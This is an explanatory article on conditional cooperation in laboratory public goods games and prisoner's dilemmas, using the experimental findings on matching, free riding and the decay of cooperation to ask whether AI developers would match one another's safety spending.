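# Conditional cooperation in laboratory experiments and whether AI developers would match one another's safety effort

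## What is conditional cooperation, and why ask about it in AI safety?

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a shared purpose only when others do. Economists study it mostly in laboratory games, in which students play for small sums of money. Companies that build advanced AI face a larger version of the same choice. The practical question is whether other developers will spend more on safety if one visibly does.

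Statements from Anthropic suggest different answers to whether AI developers would match one another's safety effort. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that within months of his company's safety policy the other companies "all followed suit". But in June 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic warned that if only one company stopped development, its rivals would race ahead. Both could be true, because adopting a written policy is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, and a company that does the first may well decline to do the second.

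Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), likened the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both would be better off if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a similar two-choice game and noted its main limitation, which is that real companies can invest different amounts and so cooperate to different degrees. The public goods game allows for degrees of cooperation and for more than two players.

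### The public goods game

In a public goods game each player divides money between a private account and a shared fund that pays everyone. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens and paid them by this formula:

*earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four players*

A token that a player keeps is worth one token to that player and nothing to the others. A token in the fund pays 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in all. So each token contributed raises the group's total by 0.6 but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off.

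Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes anything. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the other three earn 24 each. Economists call a player who contributes nothing, whatever the others do, a free rider.

The 0.4 in the formula is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player receives from one token put into the fund. In *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, Cheung (2012) states the condition that puts individual and group interests in conflict. With *n* players and a return of *a*, *n·a* must exceed 1, so that contributing benefits the group, and *a* must be below 1, so that keeping the money benefits the individual. With four players, the return must therefore lie between 0.25 and 1. A higher return reduces the contributor's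 loss and increases the group's gain. If a player contributes one token at a return of 0.3, the player loses 0.7 tokens and the group has a net gain of 0.2, while at 0.9 the player loses 0.1 and the group gains 2.6.

Here is what one player earns from each of the two extreme choices, given how many of the other three contribute all their tokens (the rest contribute none):

| Others who contribute everything | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
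|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Keeping the tokens earns 12 more in every row. Game theorists call this choice dominant because it is best for a player who cares only about money, whatever the others do. Even a player who is certain that the other three will contribute everything earns 44 by keeping all the tokens and 32 by contributing them.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the same four people play repeatedly, with a probability *δ* of another round after each one. Everyone contributes in full until somebody fails to, and from the next round on everyone keeps everything. A player who always cooperates then earns 32 a round, while one who defects earns 44 in that round and 20 in each later one. Cooperating has at least as high an expected payoff if 32 ≥ 44(1 − *δ*) + 20*δ*, which is true when *δ* is at least one half. So even entirely selfish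 players can sustain full contributions if another round is likely enough.

However, if the players know which round is the last, nothing deters them from free riding in it. Nothing then deters free riding in the round before either, and if the players are selfish and know this about each other, the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repetition also makes cooperation possible without making it likely. If everyone expects everyone else to keep their tokens, keeping them is still the best reply in every round, at any value of *δ*.

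A threshold game is a public goods game in which the group receives a benefit, or avoids a loss, only if total contributions reach a set level. A player whose contribution would bring the total to that level can have a selfish reason to contribute. Experimenters have used these games to simulate the risk of a shared catastrophe.

### Why would anyone match?

Generosity alone does not explain why people match one another's contributions. Economists have long attributed contributions to altruism or to "warm glow", the pleasure of giving itself. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that, in the linear game, both theories predict that a person gives the same amount however much the others give. Gächter (2007) draws the same contrast in *Conditional Cooperation*, where conditional cooperators contribute if they believe that others do. There are at least three possible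 reasons why one player's contribution might depend on another's.

One explanation for conditional cooperation is a preference for fairness. Cheung uses a well-known model in which people dislike earning more than others and dislike earning less at least as much. In a three-player game with a return of 0.5, contributing one more point costs a player half a point and reduces that player's earnings lead over each bigger contributor by one point. A player who values that reduction at more than half a point will match the other two if they contribute equally. If they contribute unequally, the model predicts that the same player will match only the lower contribution. A developer with these preferences would match its least careful rival, which would make it harder for others to raise standards by example.

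Strategic reciprocity means matching others because doing so brings a benefit later in a repeated relationship. It doesn't require caring about fairness. In the four-player game, a token costs its contributor 0.6. If it leads each of the other three players to contribute one extra token in the next round, the contributor gets 1.2 back.

Fischbacher and his co-authors designed their experiment to separate these two motives. Subjects played once and stated in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, a procedure called the strategy method. About half said they would contribute more when the others' average was higher. A player in a single round has no reputation to build, so these subjects must have had a motive other than strategic reciprocity.

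The last possible explanation is that people often treat what others do as evidence about what is sensible. This probably matters less in the laboratory, where the experimenter gives subjects the payoff formula. Fischbacher and colleagues also used ten control questions to check that every subject understood it. AI developers have no such formula. Askell and colleagues argue that even people who understand the technical details may find a system's safety extremely difficult to measure, and that an overconfident company may underinvest in safety as a result. A developer that sees a well-informed rival delay a release might conclude that the danger is greater than it had thought and delay its own release, without considering fairness or future favours.

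The motives are hard to tell apart when everyone is matching, but they lead to different behavior when conditions change. A developer that cares about fairness would go on matching even if nobody could observe its own effort. A strategic developer would stop in that case, or if it expected a decisive lead soon, because a decisive lead is in effect a last round. A developer that is learning from its rivals would respond to published evidence of danger as readily as to a rival's extra safety spending, and would pay little attention to a rival it thought ill-informed.

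### Safety effort as a contribution

Safety effort here means the money, staff or computing power that an AI developer commits, or the delay it accepts, to reduce the risk from its systems. Some of this effort can be measured. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

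How much a developer gives up by contributing to safety depends on where the compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. At the model's baseline budget, safety research that uses customers' compute and is concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best tested rule that also slows capability research. If that were right, a developer could contribute a lot to safety without falling behind in the race. But the model has only one lab, and with several, customers whose service gets worse could switch to a competitor.

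The public part of the benefit is whatever a developer cannot keep for itself. The clearest example is a lower risk of a catastrophe that would harm every company along with everyone else. Another is trust in the industry, since a serious accident at one company can make customers and legislators wary of every company's products. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give the standard economic account, in which companies bear the costs of safety themselves but cannot fully capture the benefits, so each has a reason to rely on the others' investment. The real case is worse than the laboratory game because most of the people whom safer AI would protect do not run AI companies, whereas the fund in the game pays only the players. Even developers who cooperated perfectly with one another might therefore invest less in safety than the public would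 want.

Other benefits go to the developer alone. Askell and colleagues list higher sales of a product that customers value more, a better reputation, and fewer lawsuits and regulatory penalties. People disagree about how large these private benefits are. In *Big Tech Split over 'AI Safety'*, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks competition and legal liability already give companies reason to build safe AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that more safety work would be "selfishly good" for the individual labs and that all of them are massively underinvesting in it. Both see a substantial private return, but only Zuckerberg suggests that companies already act on it.

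In the payoff formula, a private return of *b* on each token contributed would reduce the net cost of contributing it to 0.6 − *b*. Once *b* exceeds 0.6, a selfish player contributes whatever the others do. Safety work with that kind of return needs no reciprocity, and companies that neglect it are mistaken about their own interests. The dilemma begins when further safety work costs the developer more than it brings in. Private returns also make companies' records harder to interpret. Two companies that raise their safety spending in the same year may be matching each other, or each may be responding to the same customers and regulators.

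A single piece of work often mixes the private and public parts. Blomquist and colleagues note that reliability improvements and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, are closely tied to advances in capability. Incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from those advances. If a rival announces a large alignment budget, the money may therefore look like a contribution to the shared fund when much of it is an investment in a better product.

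The shared benefit is also not always the sum of everyone's contributions, as it is in the formula. For some risks, the least careful developer sets the level of safety for everyone, so a careful company's extra effort achieves little until the least careful ones do more. Some research problems need only one breakthrough, which everyone can then use. If a rival is already investing heavily in such a problem, it may be sensible for a company to spend its money elsewhere.

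### What the basic game leaves out

In the basic game, a free rider earns more than the others but cannot win outright by taking their market or ending the game. AI developers, however, may gain a great deal from being first. Askell and colleagues argue that this rewards a company for cutting safety to gain speed, which then pushes its competitors to do the same. We cannot tell from theory alone where this leads. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that share a risk of disaster whenever capabilities run ahead of safety. Of racing and mutual restraint, only racing can last when the risk is low, only restraint can last when it is high, and either can last in between. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a version of this position. Do they still match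 one another's restraint when falling behind puts them at a disadvantage?

The leading AI developers are also few and unequal. An experiment with four students roughly matches their number but gives each student the same 20 tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A large player may gain enough from safety to pay for it alone. A small one may think its contribution makes no difference, or may regard matching the leader's spending as more than its fair share. Does conditional cooperation persist when players are this unequal, and whose contribution do the others follow?

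Subjects in an experiment decide alone, whereas a developer's safety budget comes out of argument among executives, researchers, directors and investors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes developers as private companies with an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share, but Askell and colleagues argue that companies consist of people, many of whom care about the effects of what they build. This leaves open whether organisations reciprocate as individuals do, or whether employees' preference for fairness has little effect on the company's decisions.

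Finally, the experimenter shows players exactly what the others contributed, or lets them state in advance how they would respond to each possible contribution. Developers see much less of what other developers do. The definition of a contribution is also unsettled. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, find the boundary of capability work too fuzzy for a perfect measure. Secrecy further limits what developers can learn about one another. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

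Some of this is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on compute and a plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. In December 2026, after OpenAI had published a curve showing how well its models predict text, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's curve "in kind" (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

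Cooperation is harder to sustain when players are slow to see what others do, even if they are willing to match. In the repeated game above, if the others notice a free rider after one round, cooperation can be sustained with a probability of one half that play continues. If they take two rounds to notice, the probability has to be about 0.71, and if they take four, about 0.84. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a longer lag before capabilities become visible makes it more tempting to break away. How much of one another's safety effort must rivals be able to see before they will match it, and would they match it if they saw it all?

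## How many people contribute only if others do?

In the experiment that set the pattern for this research, half of the subjects contributed more when others did. Later studies have put the share between about a quarter and four fifths. Much of that spread depends on what researchers count as matching and how much a player gains by not matching.

### The contribution table

An ordinary round of a public goods game doesn't show who is a conditional cooperator. Someone who contributes nothing may be a free rider, or may be willing to match others' contributions but expect them to contribute nothing. Fischbacher and colleagues distinguished the two types by asking every subject for two decisions.

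Subjects first made an unconditional contribution by choosing how many of their 20 tokens to put into the fund. For the strategy method, they then filled in a contribution table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average of the others' contributions from 0 to 20. They had no time limit, and nobody knew what anyone else had chosen.

Either decision could affect a participant's earnings, because a random draw determined which one counted. After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. The other three members contributed the amounts they had chosen unconditionally. The experimenters averaged those three contributions, rounded the result, and read the selected member's contribution off the corresponding row of that member's table.

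In the paper's example, three members contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The fourth has written 5 in the row for 6, so she contributes 5 and the fund holds 23. Each member receives 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 tokens from it. She ends with 24.2 tokens, while the member who contributed 8 ends with 21.2. Her unconditional contribution of 10 is not used.

Subjects had a reason to answer every row honestly because any row could determine their earnings. A player who cared only about money would enter zero in every row. The table also removes the need to guess what others will contribute, a guess that affects the unconditional contribution.

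### What the students chose

The subjects were 44 undergraduates in Zurich, none of them studying economics, who earned about $21 on average. Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators. Another 13 (30%, rounded up to a third in the paper's abstract) entered zero in every row. Six had a "hump-shaped" schedule, in which contributions rise with the others' up to a point and then fall. Of the remaining three, one contributed a single token whatever the others did, and two showed no clear pattern.

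Here is one schedule of each kind. Subjects submitted the full-matching, free-riding and one-token schedules exactly as shown, and the other two are simplified illustrations.

| Average contribution of the others | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Imperfect matching | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Free riding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hump-shaped | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
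| One token always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly. In their tables, 11.9% of the entries were higher than that average, so when these subjects departed from full matching, they mostly did so in their own favour. The average schedule of all 44 subjects rises with the others' contributions but lies below full matching. This average may not describe a typical person. For example, if half of a group would give 12 tokens when the others gave 20, and the rest would give nothing, the average would be 6, although nobody would give that amount.

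The sample was also small. With 13 free riders among 44 people, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from roughly 18% to 44%.

The hump-shaped schedule is the hardest to explain, because these subjects matched others fairly closely up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) suggest in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* that this may help a player when most of a group's benefit arrives at a threshold, because contributions beyond the threshold are wasted. They simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. Hump-shaped players did well in groups of about 7 to 13 with step-like benefits, where they coexisted with a minority who always contributed. In a group of four with fairly steep steps, however, conditional cooperators made up about 96% of the population. The simulation therefore gives little reason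 to expect hump-shaped behaviour among a handful of AI developers, although one of them might still cut its own research on a safety problem that it thought a rival was about to solve.

### The replications, and what counts as matching

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, pooled 17 replications of the Zurich experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that researchers had not always used the same criteria to identify types, and refined the definitions to settle ambiguous cases. Their scheme gives unconditional cooperators their own category. It also replaces the original's Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the contributions, with Pearson's, which measures how closely a schedule follows a straight line.

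Later work largely confirmed the original findings. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and about 10% of participants had hump-shaped schedules. Very few people unconditionally contributed more than a minimal amount. So a developer that spent heavily on safety regardless of what its rivals did would be acting in a way that is rare among laboratory subjects.

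These types depend partly on how researchers classify people. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, note that 551 participants in earlier experiments submitted 397 different schedules, 381 of them submitted by only one person each. Only free riding and exact matching were at all common. A statistical grouping of those schedules classed 38.8% of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators, who match others' contributions one for one or nearly so. In their new experiment, the share was about a quarter.

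The usual test for a conditional cooperator is a statistically significant positive correlation between a person's contributions and the others'. This tests only the direction of the relationship, so a person can pass while giving very little. For example, suppose someone contributes nothing when the others average less than 16 tokens, and one token, a twentieth of the endowment, when they average 16 or more. The correlation is 0.74 by either Spearman's or Pearson's measure, which is easily significant over 21 rows, so this person counts as a conditional cooperator.

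*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) objects to this because someone who consistently gives less than others should not count as a cooperator. Its data come from an online questionnaire answered by 265 people in Hungary. By the 2001 rules, 80.4% of them were conditional cooperators and only 6.8% were free riders. Under the paper's stricter scheme, 42.6% matched the others' contributions exactly and another 16.6% always gave at least as much as the others. The share of free riders rose to 24.2% because the category now included people who always gave very little and people who never gave more than the others and sometimes gave less.

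Bartosch and Mischkowski (2023), in *The Importance of Reciprocity*, used the contribution table with 521 people in Germany. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) covers 134 villages in Honduras and infers each player's type from how they reacted to others over repeated rounds. The next table uses the looser definition of a conditional cooperator.

| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped |
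|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2001 | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% |
| Germany, 2023 | 521 | 79% | 7% | under 2% |
| Hungary, 2025 | 265 | 80% | 7% | 1% |
| Honduras, 2025 | about 2,600 | 48% | 9% | 3% |

Differences between rows are not good evidence of differences between nations. The Hungarian respondents were not paid, so free riding earned them nothing, although *New Categories* cites earlier comparisons in which payment made no difference. Only 138 of the Hungarian respondents answered both comprehension questions correctly. More than two thirds of the German sample had scored as prosocial on a separate measure, which may be why it contained so few free riders. In Honduras, 40% of players fitted none of the types. Matching still seems to be common across countries, and free riders a minority, though most studies that use the table come from a few rich countries.

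Which definition is better depends on the question. A developer that always does half as much safety work as its rivals is a conditional cooperator under the loose definition and a free rider under the Hungarian scheme. The loose definition is enough to show whether a rival's effort has any influence on that developer, but it gives little indication of how much safety work would get done.

### Does a person stay the same type?

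*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that tested the same people more than once. In one, Volk and co-authors asked subjects for their schedules three times over five months. Half of the subjects kept the same type throughout, and 71% of those, or about 36% of the sample, were conditional cooperators. In a study by Muller and co-authors, only 37% of subjects chose the same strategy in all five games, but 69% of those who matched in any of the first four also matched in the fifth. In two other experiments, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

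Baader and colleagues describe the five-month result as remarkably stable, yet half of the subjects changed type at least once. Both descriptions are fair, because the share of each type can stay constant while individuals switch types, as long as the switches roughly cancel out. Stable shares are good enough for predicting how a large population will behave, but much less useful for predicting what a particular company will do next year.

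Changing the payoffs has a larger effect. Baader and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. If both cooperated, each earned 500 points. A second mover who defected against a cooperator earned 600 or 800, depending on the game, and left the first mover with between 20 and 180. The subjects, 138 online workers and 152 students, played eight versions and stated in advance how they would respond to each possible first move. They learned no results until the end, so they could not react to earlier disappointments.

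In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) found that the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across eight games, and the share of free riders from 40% to 59%. More than 70% of subjects changed strategy at least once. Among the online workers in the study, only 13% were conditional cooperators in all eight games, and another 13% were free riders in all eight. Subjects matched the other player's cooperation more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defection would hurt the other player more.

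The model in which people dislike earning more than others predicts this kind of switching. Suppose a second mover loses *β* points of satisfaction for each point by which she is ahead. Matching gives her 500. Defecting gives her *T* − *β*(*T* − *S*), where *T* is her own payoff from defecting and *S* is what the first mover is left with. She therefore matches if

*β* ≥ (*T* − 500) / (*T* − *S*)

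In the game that most favours matching, *T* is 600 and *S* is 20, so a person will match only if their *β* is at least 0.17. In the least favourable game, *T* is 800 and *S* is 180, and *β* has to be at least 0.48. A person whose *β* stays at 0.3 would match in four of the eight games and defect in the other four.

Selfish people who sometimes choose at random could produce a similar pattern. To check this, Baader and his co-authors ran another experiment with 64 games and estimated how randomly each person chose and what their preferences were. About two thirds of second movers placed a significantly positive weight on the other player's earnings. Only 12% always responded selfishly to cooperation, and 6% always cooperated in return. In a later version of the paper, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait".

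In public goods games, by contrast, the share of conditional cooperators seems to depend little on the return or group size. Thöni and Volk found similar shares in experiments that varied in these respects. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, found similar types in groups of 3 and 9, at returns of 0.4 and 0.8, and again in groups of 3 and 30. The results probably differ partly because the prisoner's dilemma allows only two choices. Someone who matches others' contributions fully at a high return and by half at a low one is a conditional cooperator in both public goods games, but in the prisoner's dilemma the same drop in willingness to match can turn a cooperator into a defector.

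Fallucchi and his co-authors tested whether conditional cooperators would match low contributions as well as high ones. They changed the payoffs so that contributing something was in a player's own interest. In one of their games, a player earns the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others average 2, a player who copies them earns 0.75 less than by contributing 7, and reduces each of the others' earnings by 2. Most strong conditional cooperators did not copy the others in cases like this. They matched only when matching raised the group's earnings, and otherwise contributed whatever earned them the most.

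For AI developers this is mildly encouraging. Even a developer that is a conditional cooperator should continue safety work that is in its own interest when a rival neglects safety. The results on payoffs are more worrying, because they suggest that even a developer that cares about fairness, not just a strategic one, may stop matching a rival's safety effort when a decisive lead comes within reach. Its past cooperation, even if sincere, would then be a poor guide to its behavior.

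### Do people do what their tables say?

People might behave differently when they simply choose a contribution than when they fill in a table. Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, compared the two methods in the same people. Subjects' contributions were fairly consistent with their tables in a game played once and in the late rounds of a repeated game. Most of the inconsistencies came early in the repeated game, when subjects may have been experimenting or trying to encourage the others to contribute.

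Predicting someone's contribution requires both her table and her expectation of what others will contribute. If her table says she would contribute 5 when the others average 6, and she expects them to average 6, the prediction is 5. If she expects them to contribute nothing, the prediction is her entry for 0. Gächter and Marino Fages used this method and predicted actual cooperation in all the games they ran. After they accounted for people's tables, different beliefs about others explained most of the remaining difference in cooperation between games.

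Bartosch and Mischkowski found a related gap between willingness to match others and willingness to contribute without assurance. They asked 253 of their subjects how much they feared exploitation. The more fearful subjects contributed clearly less unconditionally (a correlation of −0.43), but their schedules rose just as steeply as other people's (a correlation of 0.01). Subjects have little reason to fear exploitation when filling in the table, because each entry tells them what the others have contributed. If AI developers resemble these subjects, some that spend little on safety today may be willing to match a rival's spending if they could verify it.

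In an earlier task in the same paper, subjects divided money between themselves and a stranger who could do nothing in return. Based on their choices, 157 were classified as individualists, who looked after their own payoff. Yet 106 of these 157 were conditional cooperators in the public goods game, and only 27 were free riders. Subjects on the selfish side of the scale did match less strongly, raising their contributions by 0.62 tokens on average for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.80 for the prosocial subjects.

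A company that makes few sacrifices on its own may still respond to a rival's sacrifice, but there are two reasons for caution. People who said they wanted to reciprocate raised their contributions much more as others contributed more, but they stated that motive after filling in the table of contributions and may have been explaining their choices to themselves. Some of the apparent matching may also be a mistake, because a selfish person who misunderstood the game could look like a conditional cooperator. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* attributes at least 40% of it to factors such as confusion.

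### From a share of types to a group of four or five

Suppose that a group of *n* actors is a random draw from a population in which a share *f* are free riders. The chance that the group contains no free rider is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For groups about as small as the set of leading AI developers, the different estimates of *f* give very different answers:

| Share of free riders | No free rider among four | No free rider among five |
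|---|---|---|
| 7% (Germany; Hungary, 2001 rules) | 75% | 70% |
| 24% (Hungary, stricter rules) | 33% | 25% |
| 30% (Zurich) | 24% | 17% |
| 50% (middle of the range in the prisoner's dilemmas) | 6% | 3% |

At the Zurich rate, about three-quarters of four-person groups would include at least one free rider. Groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators would be rarer than groups without free riders, because some people are neither. They would account for 6% of four-person groups and 3% of five-person groups. One in eleven of the Zurich students was an exact matcher, so a randomly drawn group of four would consist entirely of exact matchers about once in 15,000 draws.

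AI developers, however, are not a random sample of students. Founders choose their companies' missions, and competition may remove the companies that give up too much. Organisations also make the decision, rather than individuals. Even two people who fill in the table together may not divide into types as individuals do. Morone and Temerario (2016), in *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?*, found that just over a third of pairs were conditional cooperators and 18% were free riders.

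The formula also assumes that members' types are independent of one another, which is doubtful if types depend on payoffs. A sudden rise in the commercial value of a new model would tempt every developer at the same time, so small groups would have no free riders, or only free riders, more often than the formula predicts. If the share of free riders is 10% in calm periods and 50% in tempting ones, and the two are equally likely, the average is still 30%. But the chance that a group of four contains no free riders rises from 24% to 36%, and the chance that all four are free riders rises from under 1% to about 3%.

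Even if everyone's type were known, the outcome would still depend on what people expect from one another. Gächter argues that conditional cooperators who know the others are cooperators too should be able to keep contributions high. But four people with the full-matching schedule will each contribute 20 tokens if they expect 20 from the others, and nothing if they expect nothing.

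## Why does cooperation decay when nobody is punished?

In repeated public goods games, people usually begin by contributing about half of their tokens and then contribute less over time. Economists disagree about why. Some think that people try to match one another's contributions but give slightly less, so contributions keep falling. Others think that many players misunderstand the game at first and contribute less as they learn that keeping their tokens earns them more.

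### The usual pattern

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, gathered results from 237 public goods games with 17,940 players. They left out any game in which players could punish, reward or talk to one another. Average contributions started at 49% of players' tokens in the first round and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, they would reach about 27% in the tenth round.

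Contributions fell more steeply in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), in which 140 students in Zurich played ten rounds of the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. The average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round, which puts the trend near 2 tokens by the end, and it fell in all six sessions. The experimenters reshuffled the groups at random after every round, so the students had little reason to build a reputation.

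In each round the students also guessed how much the others in their group would contribute on average, and earned a little extra for accuracy. Their guesses fell over time too, but the average guess was higher than the average contribution in almost every round.

### Matching, but not quite

To test whether this disappointment could explain the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter also had each student fill in a contribution table, which they could combine with her guesses to predict her contributions. By the usual criteria, 55% of students were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders, 12% had tables with a hump-shaped pattern, and 10% fitted no type.

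They then estimated how the guesses changed from one round to the next:

*new expectation = 0.57 × old expectation + 0.42 × what the others just contributed + 0.12*

A student who expected the others to average 10 tokens and saw them average 6 would next expect about 8.3. The two weights add up to almost 1, so a student whose expectation came true would barely change it. Expectations therefore fell because contributions fell, not because the students were simply growing more pessimistic with time.

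To find out why contributions fell, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players with the same starting contributions and expectations as the students. When these players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens for all ten rounds. When they instead followed the students' own tables, adjusted because the students had given somewhat more than their tables specified, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

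In another version, every simulated player followed the average of all the students' tables, giving 0.96 tokens plus 42.5% of what the others gave, so nobody was a free rider. Contributions still fell at almost the same pace, although they levelled off towards the end while real contributions kept falling. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that free riders speed up the decline but that it would happen without them.

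The average schedule includes the free riders' zeros, so the simulation spread free riding evenly over everyone instead of removing it. The conclusion still holds after a rough correction. Without the 32 free riders, the average schedule of the remaining students is about 1.2 tokens plus 55% of what the others give. If four such players start at 8 tokens and each expects the others to repeat their last contributions, their contributions fall to about 3 tokens by the sixth round and level off at around 2.8. With the free riders' zeros included, contributions in the same calculation level off at around 1.7.

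### A worked example

Suppose everyone except free riders contributes 10 tokens in the first round and afterwards responds to the others' average contribution in the previous round. The table shows what each matching player contributes.

| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four full matchers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who match 80% | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
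| Three full matchers and a free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Three who match 80% and a free rider | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | under 0.1 |

In the last row, each of the three matchers sees the others contribute 10, 10 and 0, an average of 6.7. She contributes 80% of that, or 5.3. In the next round she sees 5.3, 5.3 and 0, so she contributes less again, and contributions keep falling in later rounds.

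More generally, if *k* of the *n* players match a share *m* of the others' average and the rest contribute nothing, each matcher's contribution is multiplied every round by

*m* × (*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

This factor is 0.8 when all four players match 80% of the average they see, and about 0.53 when one of the four is a free rider. If nobody contributes more than that average, the factor can reach 1 only when everyone matches it in full. To make up for one free rider, the other three would have to contribute one and a half times the average they saw, which hardly anyone in these experiments does.

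Contributions need not fall to zero, however. If the four 80% matchers would each give one token even when the others gave nothing, they would settle at 5 tokens each. Similarly, AI developers would do safety work that pays for itself even if the others did none, and with imperfect matching the final level of effort can be several times that minimum.

### Learning what pays

The rival explanation is that people contribute by mistake and gradually learn not to. The main objection dates from 1988, when, according to Fischbacher and Gächter, the economist James Andreoni showed that contributions recovered when the experimenter restarted the game. People who had learned that free riding earns more should have kept free riding. But *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with false beliefs about the payoffs. Someone who wrongly thinks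 that contributing is profitable when others contribute might well try again after a restart.

Researchers can detect such mistakes by having people play with computers. Contributing still costs the player money but benefits nobody else, so neither generosity nor fairness is a reason to contribute. Houser and Kurzban (2002) used this method in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*. They attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion and found that a fall in confusion could account for the whole decline in cooperation.

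The contribution table has the same problem. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half are conditional cooperators in that case too, and they are very unlikely to have been trying to treat the computers fairly.

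The most informative experiment on this side is by Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. Their 616 participants in Lausanne first played one round with three computers. The experimenters told them that the computers would choose at random, yet 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. When they then played with people, they began by contributing a little under half of their tokens. Most of what looks like initial generosity was therefore present even when no other person could benefit from it.

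The participants then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. What they saw after each round depended on their group:

| What players saw after each round | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.0 percentage points |
| The others' contributions | 1.9 points |
| Their own earnings | 3.6 points |
| Both | about 3.4 points |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what the others contributed. This difference is hard to explain if disappointment drives the decline, because players who saw the others' contributions knew everything that could disappoint them and could have calculated their own earnings from the payoff formula. Yet when the experimenters also displayed those earnings, contributions fell about 1.5 points a round faster.

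After the nine rounds, everyone played once more with computers, and contributions had dropped most among those who had seen their earnings. Seeing the loss in money might have made disappointed cooperators feel more cheated, but a grudge against other people shouldn't affect how someone plays with a random-number generator.

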